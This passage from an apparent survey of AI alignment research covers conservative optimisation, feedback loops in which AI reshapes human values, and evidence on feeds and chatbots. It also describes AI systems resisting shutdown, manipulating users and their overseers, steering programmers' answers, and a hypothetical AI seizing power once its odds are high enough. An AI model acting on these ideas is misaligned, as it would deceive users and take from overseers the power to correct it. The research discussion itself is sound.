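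*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose designers choose how pessimistic it is. The agent considers many possible models of how the world works and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold the designers set, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models. If the threshold is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause certain kinds of event, and the designers don't have to name those events in advance. The proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and the required calculation is far too large to carry out.

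Practical versions are cruder. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) assigns the lowest possible value to every output the original model would never produce, so the optimiser chooses only familiar ones. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent to do well under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In five simulated settings, its agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

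Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. *GAINS* (2026), a study of robots that learn with human help, found that too much pessimism can keep a robot from using its most rewarding actions.

Pessimistic scoring doesn't replace a limit on the search either. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), a robot generated several candidate actions and took the one that a pessimistic evaluator scored highest. As it generated more candidates, the predicted advantage of the chosen action kept growing, but the robot's success rate collapsed. The same evaluator helped when it could only make small corrections to what the robot would have done anyway.

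### Whether a scientifically able AI would be careful anyway

Roger Dearnaley argues in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would already be cautious about optimising with an incomplete model. Every practical scientific model works only within some range. Physicists have a theory that covers nearly all known particles, but chemists and biologists use other models because nobody can do the calculations that would connect them. An AI that does original research must therefore recognise when it is leaving a model's range, compare rival hypotheses, and correct for the optimiser's curse.

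A value learner's model of what people want, like its other models, is reliable only within a limited range. To predict whether people will welcome a result, the AI needs to be within the range of both its model of what will happen and its model of how people will feel about it. Dearnaley concludes that the AI would stay within both ranges except for cautious experiments, and would want to study human preferences before going further. He suggests that the pace of change might then depend less on inventing things than on asking people which new possibilities they want.

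He adds that how pessimistic an AI should be depends on current conditions, because mistakes tend to push the world towards disorder, which is much worse than a functioning city but better than a minefield. An AI should therefore expect its errors to do harm in most places people live, but not where conditions are already worse than disorder.

The argument is persuasive about what an AI would be able to notice, since it would be odd for an AI to run excellent drug trials and never suspect that its data on human happiness had limits. But it applies only to an AI whose goal is what people really want. If training has produced an AI whose goal is a high score from a reward model, that AI would have no reason to care that the score is unreliable in strange conditions, and it might understand that people would hate the outcome. Dearnaley accepts this restriction and expects disaster from a capable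 AI with a fixed goal written by people.

Even a sincere value learner could misjudge where its model stops working, as the family's program did when it badly underestimated its own error. Scientists learn the limits of their models partly from failed experiments. A physics experiment may fail within seconds, but people can take decades to find out that a way of life was bad for them. Dearnaley concedes that the limits of a model's range are always somewhat uncertain, because one can nearly always invent a contrived hypothesis in which a well-tested model fails in some narrow case. He also knows of no way to build the caution he describes from current deep learning alone. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect more capable value learners to behave better, but no reason to leave out the other limits.

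### Asking for help

A pessimistic agent learns little because it avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give theirs a mentor, who may be a person. At each step the agent samples one plausible model each of the world and the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate for its own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

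Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls towards zero, but they don't say how long this takes. In their design the mentor acts rather than just watching for trouble. They point out that a person may be unable to recognise a complicated plan that leads to disaster, but would never stumble into it. The design partly answers Conitzer's worry about people judging an AI far more capable than they are, since the mentor never has to assess the AI's plans.

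*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Benjamin Plaut and others, shows that, in general, a learner either keeps asking a mentor for help with a fixed share of its decisions or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, both the share of decisions the learner asks about and the amount by which it does worse than the mentor can fall towards zero. A society that changes quickly is a hard case because it keeps producing situations unlike any the mentor has dealt with.

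Asking people what to do could also fix the weakness in learned imitations that an optimiser would exploit. Cohen and colleagues propose limiting the AI's KL divergence from an imitator that asks when it is unsure, instead of spreading its probability over things people might do. In theory this removes the weakness, but nobody has tested it because no one has a practical version of the imitator yet.

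All these designs need the agent to recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation, and an overconfident agent, like the sandwich drone, would not ask the mentor for help. The mentor must also know what to do, and people may not know this in a new kind of society.

### Whether these limits block the solutions people want

People want advanced AI largely because it might do things that nobody has done before, and all these methods discourage that. Cohen and Hutter's agent would be as reluctant to cure a disease for the first time as to cause a new kind of accident, and would have to leave the cure to its mentor. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an AI's capabilities also limits its value, and call for methods that reduce the risk without making the AI less valuable.

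A quantilizer's trade-off between usefulness and safety is easy to calculate. Suppose one in a million of the research plans that a good scientist might propose would cure a disease, and one in a billion would cause a catastrophe. At q = 0.1, the AI would find a cure at most once in 100,000 attempts. At q = 0.000001, it could find a cure every time, but the chance of catastrophe could be as high as one in a thousand. If catastrophic plans were as common as cures, any q that made a cure likely could make a catastrophe just as likely. The method is therefore most useful when the trusted source is already good at the task and rarely does anything terrible.

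Laidlaw and colleagues' results show that limiting optimisation sacrifices much more performance in some tasks than in others. With the chi-squared penalty on situations and actions, the agents achieved about 84% of the possible improvement over trusted behaviour in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 11% in the epidemic task. A developer would lose little by keeping the limit in the first two cases, but would be strongly tempted to loosen it in the third, especially if competitors were doing so.

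Taylor suggested choosing a restricted domain in which the AI must have a low impact, without requiring a low impact overall. Designers might require a medical AI to stay close to ordinary practice when it obtains money, runs trials and deals with patients, but let its discoveries change medicine a great deal. This approach suits problems where designers can say in advance which domain needs protecting. It is much less useful for redesigning an economy or a school system, where almost everything that matters is a side effect of something else.

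Once people have lived with a new arrangement and approved of it, designers can also add it to the trusted distribution, the behaviour that the AI treats as normal, and start the next round from there. After ten rounds at q = 0.1, something that people would originally have done once in ten billion choices could be routine. The bound on harm, measured from the original habits, would have grown by the same factor, so by then nearly all the protection would come from people's judgement between rounds.

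## When the AI changes the people it learns from

Gradual value learning relies on people to report how each step has gone, but the steps can change the people. Suppose the family's dinner program serves more and more ready meals because they are cheap, and after a year the children prefer them to home cooking. The family's honest ratings rise, but part of the rise comes from the program changing their tastes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for repeated correction doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the AI never influences the person's judgement.

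### A model that changes its own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually cope by *retraining*, which means repeatedly deploying a model, collecting new data and fitting a new model to the data.

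In a simple invented case, a video platform predicts how many hours a week people will watch a certain kind of video, and promotes those videos according to its prediction. If the prediction is θ, people watch 1 + εθ hours on average. They would watch 1 hour without promotion, and ε measures how strongly the platform influences them. Each time the platform retrains its model, it sets θ to the average it has just observed.

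| Round | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 32 |

With ε = 0.5, the prediction settles at 1/(1 − ε) = 2 hours a week. With ε = 1.2, it keeps growing and by round 19 exceeds the 168 hours in a week. Real limits would stop the growth before then, but they would have little to do with what people wanted.

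Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to settle:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. In the formula that scores the model's errors, γ is the minimum curvature and β limits how fast the slope can change. For squared error, as in the video example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Each round then multiplies the distance to the settled point by at most εβ/γ. At ε = 0.5, the distance falls below 1% of its starting value within seven rounds, but at ε = 0.9 it can take 44.

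Retraining may never settle if the condition fails or if people's response changes abruptly. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a jam and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts that it will be clear. Every prediction is then wrong, and each retraining reverses it, without end. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions to networks of people, to several competing models and to people who lose trust after bad predictions. The convergence proofs for these extensions also need some limit on how strongly the models affect the data.

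### Why a settled model can still do harm

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the model that retraining settles on is usually not the best one. Their formula also fits a bank with two groups of borrowers. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of the other would repay if the bank's predictions had no effect, but that a prediction above or below 50% raises or lowers the actual repayment rate by a fifth of the difference. With retraining, the predictions settle at 75% and 25%. The groups now repay at exactly those rates, so the bank sees no error, although five more people in every hundred in the second group default because of how it treated them.

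The model with the lowest average error, counting its effect on the data, would predict about 83% and 17%. These predictions would be slightly wrong, since actual repayment would be about 77% and 23%. Their average squared error would still be lower than the settled model's, at 0.183 against 0.188, because they push the groups' repayment rates further apart and so make each borrower easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the settled and best models are close together when predictions only weakly influence the data. But "best" here refers only to accuracy, and borrowers gain nothing from being easy to predict.

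A value model can settle in the same way. Once the children like ready meals, the program predicts that the family will rate the meals highly, and the family does. People who correct an AI look for a gap between what it predicted and what they report, and here they would find none.

### Recovering what people wanted before

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) is more optimistic about strong influence. He assumes that part of the outcome, such as the quality of a video, doesn't depend on the model, and he calls this part the stable signal. A penalty on large predictions can then stop a runaway loop. With a penalty of size δ, the video platform's prediction settles whenever ε is below 1 + δ. At ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, it settles at 1/(1.5 − 1.2), or about 3.3 hours.

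That is still far from the 1 hour people would watch unprompted, but two rounds of retraining are enough to work out that figure. In the runaway column, the prediction went from 1 to 2.2 to 3.64. The second rise, 1.44, is 1.2 times the first rise of 1.2, so ε = 1.2. Subtracting the platform's influence (1.2 × 1) from the first retrained prediction (2.2) leaves the original 1 hour.

Hardt concludes that if a click depends 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and only 10% on quality, suitably controlled retraining will still eventually rank items by quality. This holds when the platform influences every item equally. Suppose instead that without promotion people would watch documentaries for 2 hours and quarrels for 1, and that promotion doesn't affect documentary viewing but does affect quarrel viewing, with an ε of 0.8. Retraining then settles at 2 hours for documentaries and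 5 for quarrels, which reverses the order.

The platform could still recover the original figures by measuring its influence on each kind of video separately. But Hardt shows that this calculation fails if the signal or the influence drifts over time, unless the platform knows how. Human values may also drift, and an AI that reshapes society could change the part of people's tastes that the calculation treats as fixed.

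### An AI that steers the answers it gets

A value learner treats an owner's praise as evidence, so it seems to have no reason to get praise by trickery as long as it cannot affect which values it ends up with. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses an example from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard to show what can happen when the AI can affect them.

An AI considers it equally likely that only cakes have value or that only deaths do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which has value. It has worked out that they would answer "cake". If it asks, it will care only about cakes and bake one, which scores 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, each counting half, which scores 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have made a great effort to get the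 same answer from its programmers.

A capable AI could also influence what people say. It could question people when they are tired, choose whom to ask, or use leading questions and ambiguous words. Armstrong adds that in extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

The AI in the example goes wrong because it can predict the answer but has not yet learned from it. Armstrong proposes a rule called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the average probability that the AI expects to give to any account of values. The rule allows open questions. If both answers are equally likely, asking will move the probability of "cake" from 50% to either 0% or 100%, and the average stays at 50%. If the AI is sure that the answer will be "cake", it must already care only about cakes, so it gains nothing by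 staying silent. The rule must also hold conditional on any fact. Otherwise the AI could still avoid hearing a statement like "the right option is whichever is harder to make", which favours neither account on average but would lower the AI's expected score.

Nobody has shown how to build an AI that obeys the full rule, so Armstrong offers a simpler design based on compensation. Suppose the AI expects to score 10 under its old goal and 4 under the new one. When people change the goal, the AI receives the 6-point difference, so it has no reason to resist or seek the change. But such an AI would sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain now, and it might not maintain the correction system.

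### Giving no credit for changing people

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2001 that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices and treat it as a reward. The danger is that the AI would alter people so they always look happy. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) removes this motive by using people's current values to judge the future. Suppose the family rates home cooking at 8 and ready meals at 4, but would rate ready meals at 9 after a year of eating them. Under Hibbard's rule, the program uses the current ratings of 8 and 4, so it gains no reward by changing the family's tastes.

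In his design, the AI builds a detailed model of each person, shows the modelled person an interactive simulation of a possible future, and records a rating between 0 and 1. It then combines the ratings. The list of people is fixed when the AI makes its plan, so the AI cannot gain by creating people who are easy to please. A person who would be dead in that future counts as zero, so the AI cannot gain by killing people who are hard to please.

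Hibbard doesn't want today's values to govern for ever, just as people now wouldn't want to be governed by the prejudices of past centuries. His AI therefore relearns people's values at regular intervals, whether or not this serves its current goal. Hibbard's rule removes the AI's reason to change people on purpose, but relearning means that accidental changes still affect what it learns. Even if a program served ready meals only because they were cheap, the children's new tastes would count in full at the next update.

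### Which version of a person should judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the general problem mathematically. In the model, a person's values can change at every step, and the AI's actions can change them. In the main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, and from then on each one scores +100. Over ten steps, an AI that counts Bob's satisfaction at each moment scores −100 + 900 = 800 by converting him. By his original values, the same ten steps score −1,000.

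Judging everything by Bob's initial values prevents this, but that approach fails if Bob is already a believer when the AI arrives. The AI then keeps him supplied, and if he begins to doubt, it draws him back to his beliefs. Updating the AI's model of his values doesn't help, because Bob would confirm that he wants more.

Another of their examples adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable and he would come to hate it. An AI that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

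Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose values should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Values that judge the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's values at the end | Early objections count for nothing, so the AI has even more freedom to change people |
| The person's values at the start | Old values become locked in, or the person ends up like Derek |
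| The values the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on those values, and may still change them |
| Current values, with any effect on values forbidden | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Current values, looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI becomes less capable |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
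| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may prefer the AI's absence | Often only inaction qualifies |

The usual way of training chatbots resembles the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering.

Having the AI plan fewer steps ahead is an imperfect fix. An AI that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, since −100 + 100 is zero. But an AI that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which pleases people now and loses their trust later. An AI that planned further ahead would take that loss into account.

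Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that all influence is bad, since people go to teachers and therapists to change. The same numbers that describe Bob could describe someone who dislikes exercise at first and is later glad of it, so one can't tell from the mathematics alone whether an influence is welcome. The researchers are cautiously hopeful, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

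### When people's own judgement fails

Even if nobody's values change, people may be poor judges of conditions they have never experienced. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that if learned models are unreliable outside their training data, there is little reason to expect human judgement to be different. An AI designed to help could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt. It could also offer pleasures that some part of them cannot resist, such as far more addictive versions of today's games. When it searches for whatever people will like most, it is in effect searching for cases where their judgement is wrong.

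One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem to be conscious have evolved by accident. Few people can say confidently whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, or whether it matters if the player saves it first, never intends to resume it, or knows that identical creatures are living in another copy. Refusing to switch anything off isn't a safe default, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

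Others reply that people can often tell when their intuitions have stopped working and can then reason explicitly, which has served them well in conditions very different from those humans evolved in. People can also use gut feelings to check their reasoning, for instance when a grand theory calls for mass killing. Wei Dai accepts both points but doubts that these checks would withstand a powerful AI producing arguments that are persuasive and wrong. He also expects people to use their own AIs to manipulate others. Training an AI to persuade people is easy because success is easy to measure. Training one to protect them is harder because nobody has a clear test that separates manipulation from useful information.

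Dearnaley expects capable value learners to be careful about the limits of their models, but he sees a separate problem in the goal itself. An AI told to give people what they value can meet that goal by changing what they value. Its own goal stays the same throughout, just as someone can keep wanting to wear the latest fashion while the fashion changes. If the AI has any preference, it may favour human values that are simple and easy to satisfy. He thinks genetic engineering and brain implants would make this problem much worse, because they could alter parts of human nature that upbringing and argument barely affect.

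### Evidence from social media

Social media companies have run this kind of loop on billions of people. They rank posts by predicted clicks, replies and viewing time. People react to the posts they see, and those reactions are used to train the next model. This resembles the first row of the table above, in which the AI serves people's tastes at each moment.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the posts it chose for 806 users with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the ranking chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose, and said these posts made them feel worse about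 their political opponents. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but may also have shown them more of what they already agreed with.

An audit can show what people see, but not whether it changes them. In two experiments around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta found no measurable change in attitudes. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, cut what users saw from like-minded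 sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

These results are evidence against the idea that a ranking algorithm quickly changes whatever people believe. They are weaker evidence about slow effects, because participants had already used the platforms for years. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?*, also point out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking during the study period, so the comparison was with an unusual version of the algorithm.

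More recent trials on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that moved hostile political posts up or down their feeds. After ten days during the 2024 election campaign, warmth towards the other party had risen by about 2 points on a 100-point scale among volunteers who saw fewer of these posts, and fallen by about the same amount among those who saw more.

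Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking on made people's views on several current issues more conservative. It did not significantly change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other side. Switching the ranking off had no comparable opposite effect. The ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

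This asymmetry may partly explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes, since their experiment also removed a ranking that people had used for a long time. It is also a problem for gradual value learning, because people's opinions may not return to what they were after an AI reverses a step.

### Evidence from chatbots

Chatbots can change people's opinions through argument. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their belief with GPT-4. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This is the reverse of Bob's case, and most people would call it an improvement.

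Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as half, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers had told the models to persuade people, so the experiment measured their ability to do so and provides little evidence about whether a chatbot would try unasked.

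Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to that question in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Averaging over all users would have mostly hidden the problem. Real people may be harder to exploit than simulated users, or more likely to complain.

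A chatbot could also narrow people's opinions without trying to persuade anyone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a whole population confidently holding false beliefs because of a feedback loop. In its mathematical model, the loop and too much trust in the AI together cause lock-in. Suppose an AI learns from 100 people's opinions and reports the average, and each person treats the report as new evidence. After ten rounds, they may be as confident as if they had heard 1,000 independent opinions, although there were only 100. If the original average was wrong, few people would still be unsure enough to question it.

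In the paper's simulations, opinions became less diverse well before they locked in, so a loss of diversity might serve as an early warning. The researchers looked for this loss in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The range of concepts in those conversations narrowed around the release of new model versions, which the researchers describe as partial support for the hypothesis. A new version may also attract different users or different tasks, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the models changed how anyone thinks.

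### Finding a judge the AI has not influenced

One response to the problem of an AI affecting the people who judge it is to rely on what people would think after careful reflection. Yudkowsky's version, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Dearnaley objects that nobody can compute this very far ahead, because culture develops chaotically, with small differences growing into large ones, and because the AI would have to predict its own future discoveries.

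Wei Dai suggests a narrower version, in which the AI's final goal refers to the considered judgement of idealised people. They might be simulated copies of real people, living in familiar surroundings where nobody can manipulate them. The AI would learn from real people in the meantime, but could stop relying on them if their values became corrupted. Because of their isolation, the idealised people may know less about a new way of life than the people living it. The AI could also be wrong about whose values had become corrupted, which would be dangerous because it would then have a reason to overrule the people trying to correct it.

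Going back to people's earlier values avoids all this prediction and needs only good records. But earlier values are least informative about new things. Survey answers from the 2020s would be little help in judging brain implants that nobody had used. Dearnaley adds that averaging values over a long period only delays the drift.

A more practical reply is to keep some groups away from the AI and compare them with groups that use it. If people in towns with the video platform watch 2 hours and people in similar towns without it watch 1, the difference shows the platform's influence even though its predictions look perfect. In Hardt's analysis of language models trained partly on their own output, a fairly small supply of outside data is enough to draw the model toward the source of that data. If a tenth of each round's data comes from a source that the model doesn't affect, the model's distance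 from that source shrinks by a tenth every round, whereas with no such data it doesn't shrink at all.

Unaffected groups are hard to maintain, because people in the comparison towns have relatives in the others, read the same news and live under the same laws. The social media experiments have this weakness too, because someone with a time-ordered feed still lives among people whose feeds are ranked. A difference between the towns also doesn't show which has the better values, since a conversation with an AI can change people for the better, as when the chatbot persuaded some people to give up a conspiracy theory.

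Slowing down helps with some feedback loops more than others. Suppose an app predicts how many thousand cars above or below normal a road will carry, and drivers react so strongly against the forecast θ that the true figure is 1 − 1.2θ. If the app starts with a forecast of 1 and fully retrains on the true figure each time, its next forecasts are −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, and the swings keep growing. If it moves its forecast only halfway to the true figure each time, it settles near 0.45 within a few rounds.

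Caution of this kind slows a self-reinforcing loop but doesn't stop it. If the video platform with ε = 1.2 moves only a tenth of the way each round, its prediction still keeps growing, reaching 32 hours after about 92 rounds instead of ten. The extra time is useful if people are measuring the platform's influence and are prepared to reduce it. But the first rise is now 0.12 hours instead of 1.2, small enough that viewers could easily mistake it for an ordinary change in their own habits.

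## Irreversible change, sudden jumps in ability and the cost of delay

Small steps protect people only if harm becomes visible while they can still undo it. The family can try 12 hours of planned free time, dislike it and go back to 10 the following week. A country that lets AI tutors replace its teachers may be unable to reverse the change. If the damage to children takes eight years to show, most of the teachers will have found other work by then, and the colleges that trained them will have closed.

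The country could make the change easier to undo instead of slowing it down. If it kept a fifth of its schools as they were, it would still have people who could train new teachers. But some changes are permanent from the start, such as the extinction of a species or the publication of a dangerous discovery.

### The value of waiting to find out

Economists have studied permanent decisions under uncertainty since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a version of the problem in which someone owns wild land and can develop it now or later. Development is permanent, and the owner will know more about its costs and benefits later. *Option value* is the owner's average gain from being able to use that knowledge.

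*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives a two-period example whose numbers can also describe the AI tutors. The change is permanent and costs 1. Its benefits are equally likely to be worth 4 or 0, so going ahead now is worth −1 + 2 = 1 on average. If the country waits one period and learns which is true, it will go ahead only in the good case, gaining 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average.

Suppose a gain next period is worth β times as much as the same gain now, where β is less than 1. Waiting is then worth 1.5β, which is better than going ahead whenever β is above 2/3. At β = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35. If the country waited without learning anything, it would get only 0.9, and the difference of 0.45 is the option value. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation leaves out this option value and would support going ahead at once, because the average result is positive.

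The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if people won't learn anything by waiting. Many effects of a new technology appear only when people use it, so a country that simply waited might learn nothing about AI tutors. It could instead try them in a tenth of its schools.

| What the country does | Average value at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Goes ahead everywhere now | 1 |
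| Waits and learns nothing | 0.9 |
| Waits and learns the truth from elsewhere | 1.35 |
| Tries a tenth of schools and learns the truth | 1.32 |
| Tries a tenth of schools, but the harm does not show in time | 0.91 |

If the country can learn only through use, a trial is the best choice, and it leaves the country only slightly worse off than if it could learn without giving anything up. But if the harm appears only after the trial ends, the country will have delayed most of the benefits for nothing and will still make the mistake everywhere.

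The evidence must also be good enough to change the decision. Suppose waiting produces a verdict that may be wrong. If the verdict is right less than 75% of the time, the country should go ahead even when it is unfavourable, so the verdict is useless. Waiting is better than going ahead at once only if the verdict is right more than about 81% of the time.

Option value is sometimes small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified extra conservation but mattered considerably less than properly valuing the forests' ordinary benefits. Waiting can also do permanent harm. A government that delays action on climate change avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet keeps warming. Similarly, patients may die while regulators study a medical AI, before they can benefit from the findings.

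### Whether there will be a second try

Option value depends on people keeping the power to choose, and an AI able to resist correction could take that power away. Optimists expect people to get plenty of practice at correcting AI before such a system exists. People usually improve a technology a little at a time, learn where it goes wrong, and rely on it more as it gets better. For example, engineers don't sell a self-driving car that can't stay on the road. On this view, an AI with faulty values is dangerous mainly if its abilities jump so far between versions that lessons from the last version no longer apply.

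Yudkowsky and Soares disagree in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future at the point where an AI becomes able to kill everyone and to stop people from changing its goals. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods must work after it "on the first try" (quoted in Adler's review of the book). In online material for the book, they compare this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to test whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. In the town he knows that people are watching and can throw him out, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

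Boaz Barak of OpenAI replies in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI systems will do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, and perhaps later run a town and a province, rather than go straight from running a town to running a country. He finds it very unlikely that systems with bad intentions would hide them perfectly at every stage while making mistakes at everything else. He therefore expects increasingly serious failures well before one that could kill everyone. He doesn't think this guarantees safety, because people could ignore every warning.

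The agents that attacked outside computer systems in 2026 and the deceptive model that OpenAI scrapped that year fit Barak's expectation so far. But people know about only the deceptions they detect, so these cases are weak evidence that people would catch a more capable system.

Even if abilities improve steadily, behaviour could change suddenly. One commenter on Barak's essay imagines an AI whose chance of successfully seizing power rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once the chance reaches 23%. For 22 days nobody would see anything wrong. Barak answers that there would be many copies of the AI, as well as other companies' models, and people would probably catch some of them. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 1% chance of being caught, the chance that none was caught would be about 1 in 23,000. But copies of the same model tend to make the same decisions, so the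 real chance of that could be far higher.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* predicts a sharp break because it treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. A system that had only just acquired it would still rely mostly on specialised abilities, so researchers who experimented on that system would mostly learn how to control those abilities. Their methods would fail once general reasoning took over. Barak thinks there will be no single break, because seizing power would require several skills, such as hacking and biology, and AI is likely to acquire them at different times.

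Even without a sudden jump in ability, rapid progress could leave people too little time to correct an AI's faults. In Barak's illustration of fast self-improvement, an AI takes eight months to train its successor, which takes four months to train the next, and so on. If people needed a month to find and correct the faults in each version, they would fall behind by the fifth. Barak doubts that progress will be this fast, partly because building new hardware takes time. Developers would also have to avoid a fatal fault in every version. If each of ten successive versions had a 5% chance of one, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60%.

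A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on open questions, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Whether the thesis is right may also depend on the kind of AI. If an AI sincerely tries to learn human values, gradual deployment should expose many of its mistakes early, but not those that appear only in conditions that a more powerful AI could create. Because of those mistakes, a large jump in ability is dangerous even if the AI hides nothing.

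### Why a confident AI might resist correction

A sincere value learner might still resist correction if it were sure that people were wrong. The *off-switch game*, from research on assistance games, is a simple model of this. A robot has a plan that might help or harm a person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch the robot off.

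Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Carrying it out is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which value is correct, waiting for their decision is worth 5 on average, because they will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. A robot with the same goals as the person will therefore wait, and has no reason to disable the switch.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and a small chance of human error can reverse it.

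| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person is always right | Value of waiting if the person is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 4.92 |
| 90% | 8.4 | 9 | 8.90 |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.9 | 9.80 |

At 99% confidence, the robot would rather act than wait for someone who makes one mistake in a hundred. This is reasonable if the robot is right 99% of the time, but an overconfident robot will override people in exactly the cases where they could have corrected it. Clark (2026) likewise notes in *The Veto Variable* that uncertain AI systems prefer to defer only under some conditions, including well-calibrated confidence and rational human judgment.

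This is a problem for gradual value learning because the AI should become more confident with each successful step. By the time it takes large steps, it may have little reason left to accept correction. A well-calibrated AI would become less certain again in unfamiliar conditions, but the family's overconfident program did not. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* also gives as one reason for pessimism that uncertainty about values doesn't remove the main obstacles to building an AI that accepts correction. An example is the AI that stopped listening to objections once it had scanned a brain.

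Clark considers an AI that no longer questions its goal or its own competence. Such an AI expects to achieve less of its goal, whatever that goal is, if people might override its decisions. An AI that wants everyone to live well has no reason to harm humanity as a whole, but it may have reason to manipulate the few people who control the override.

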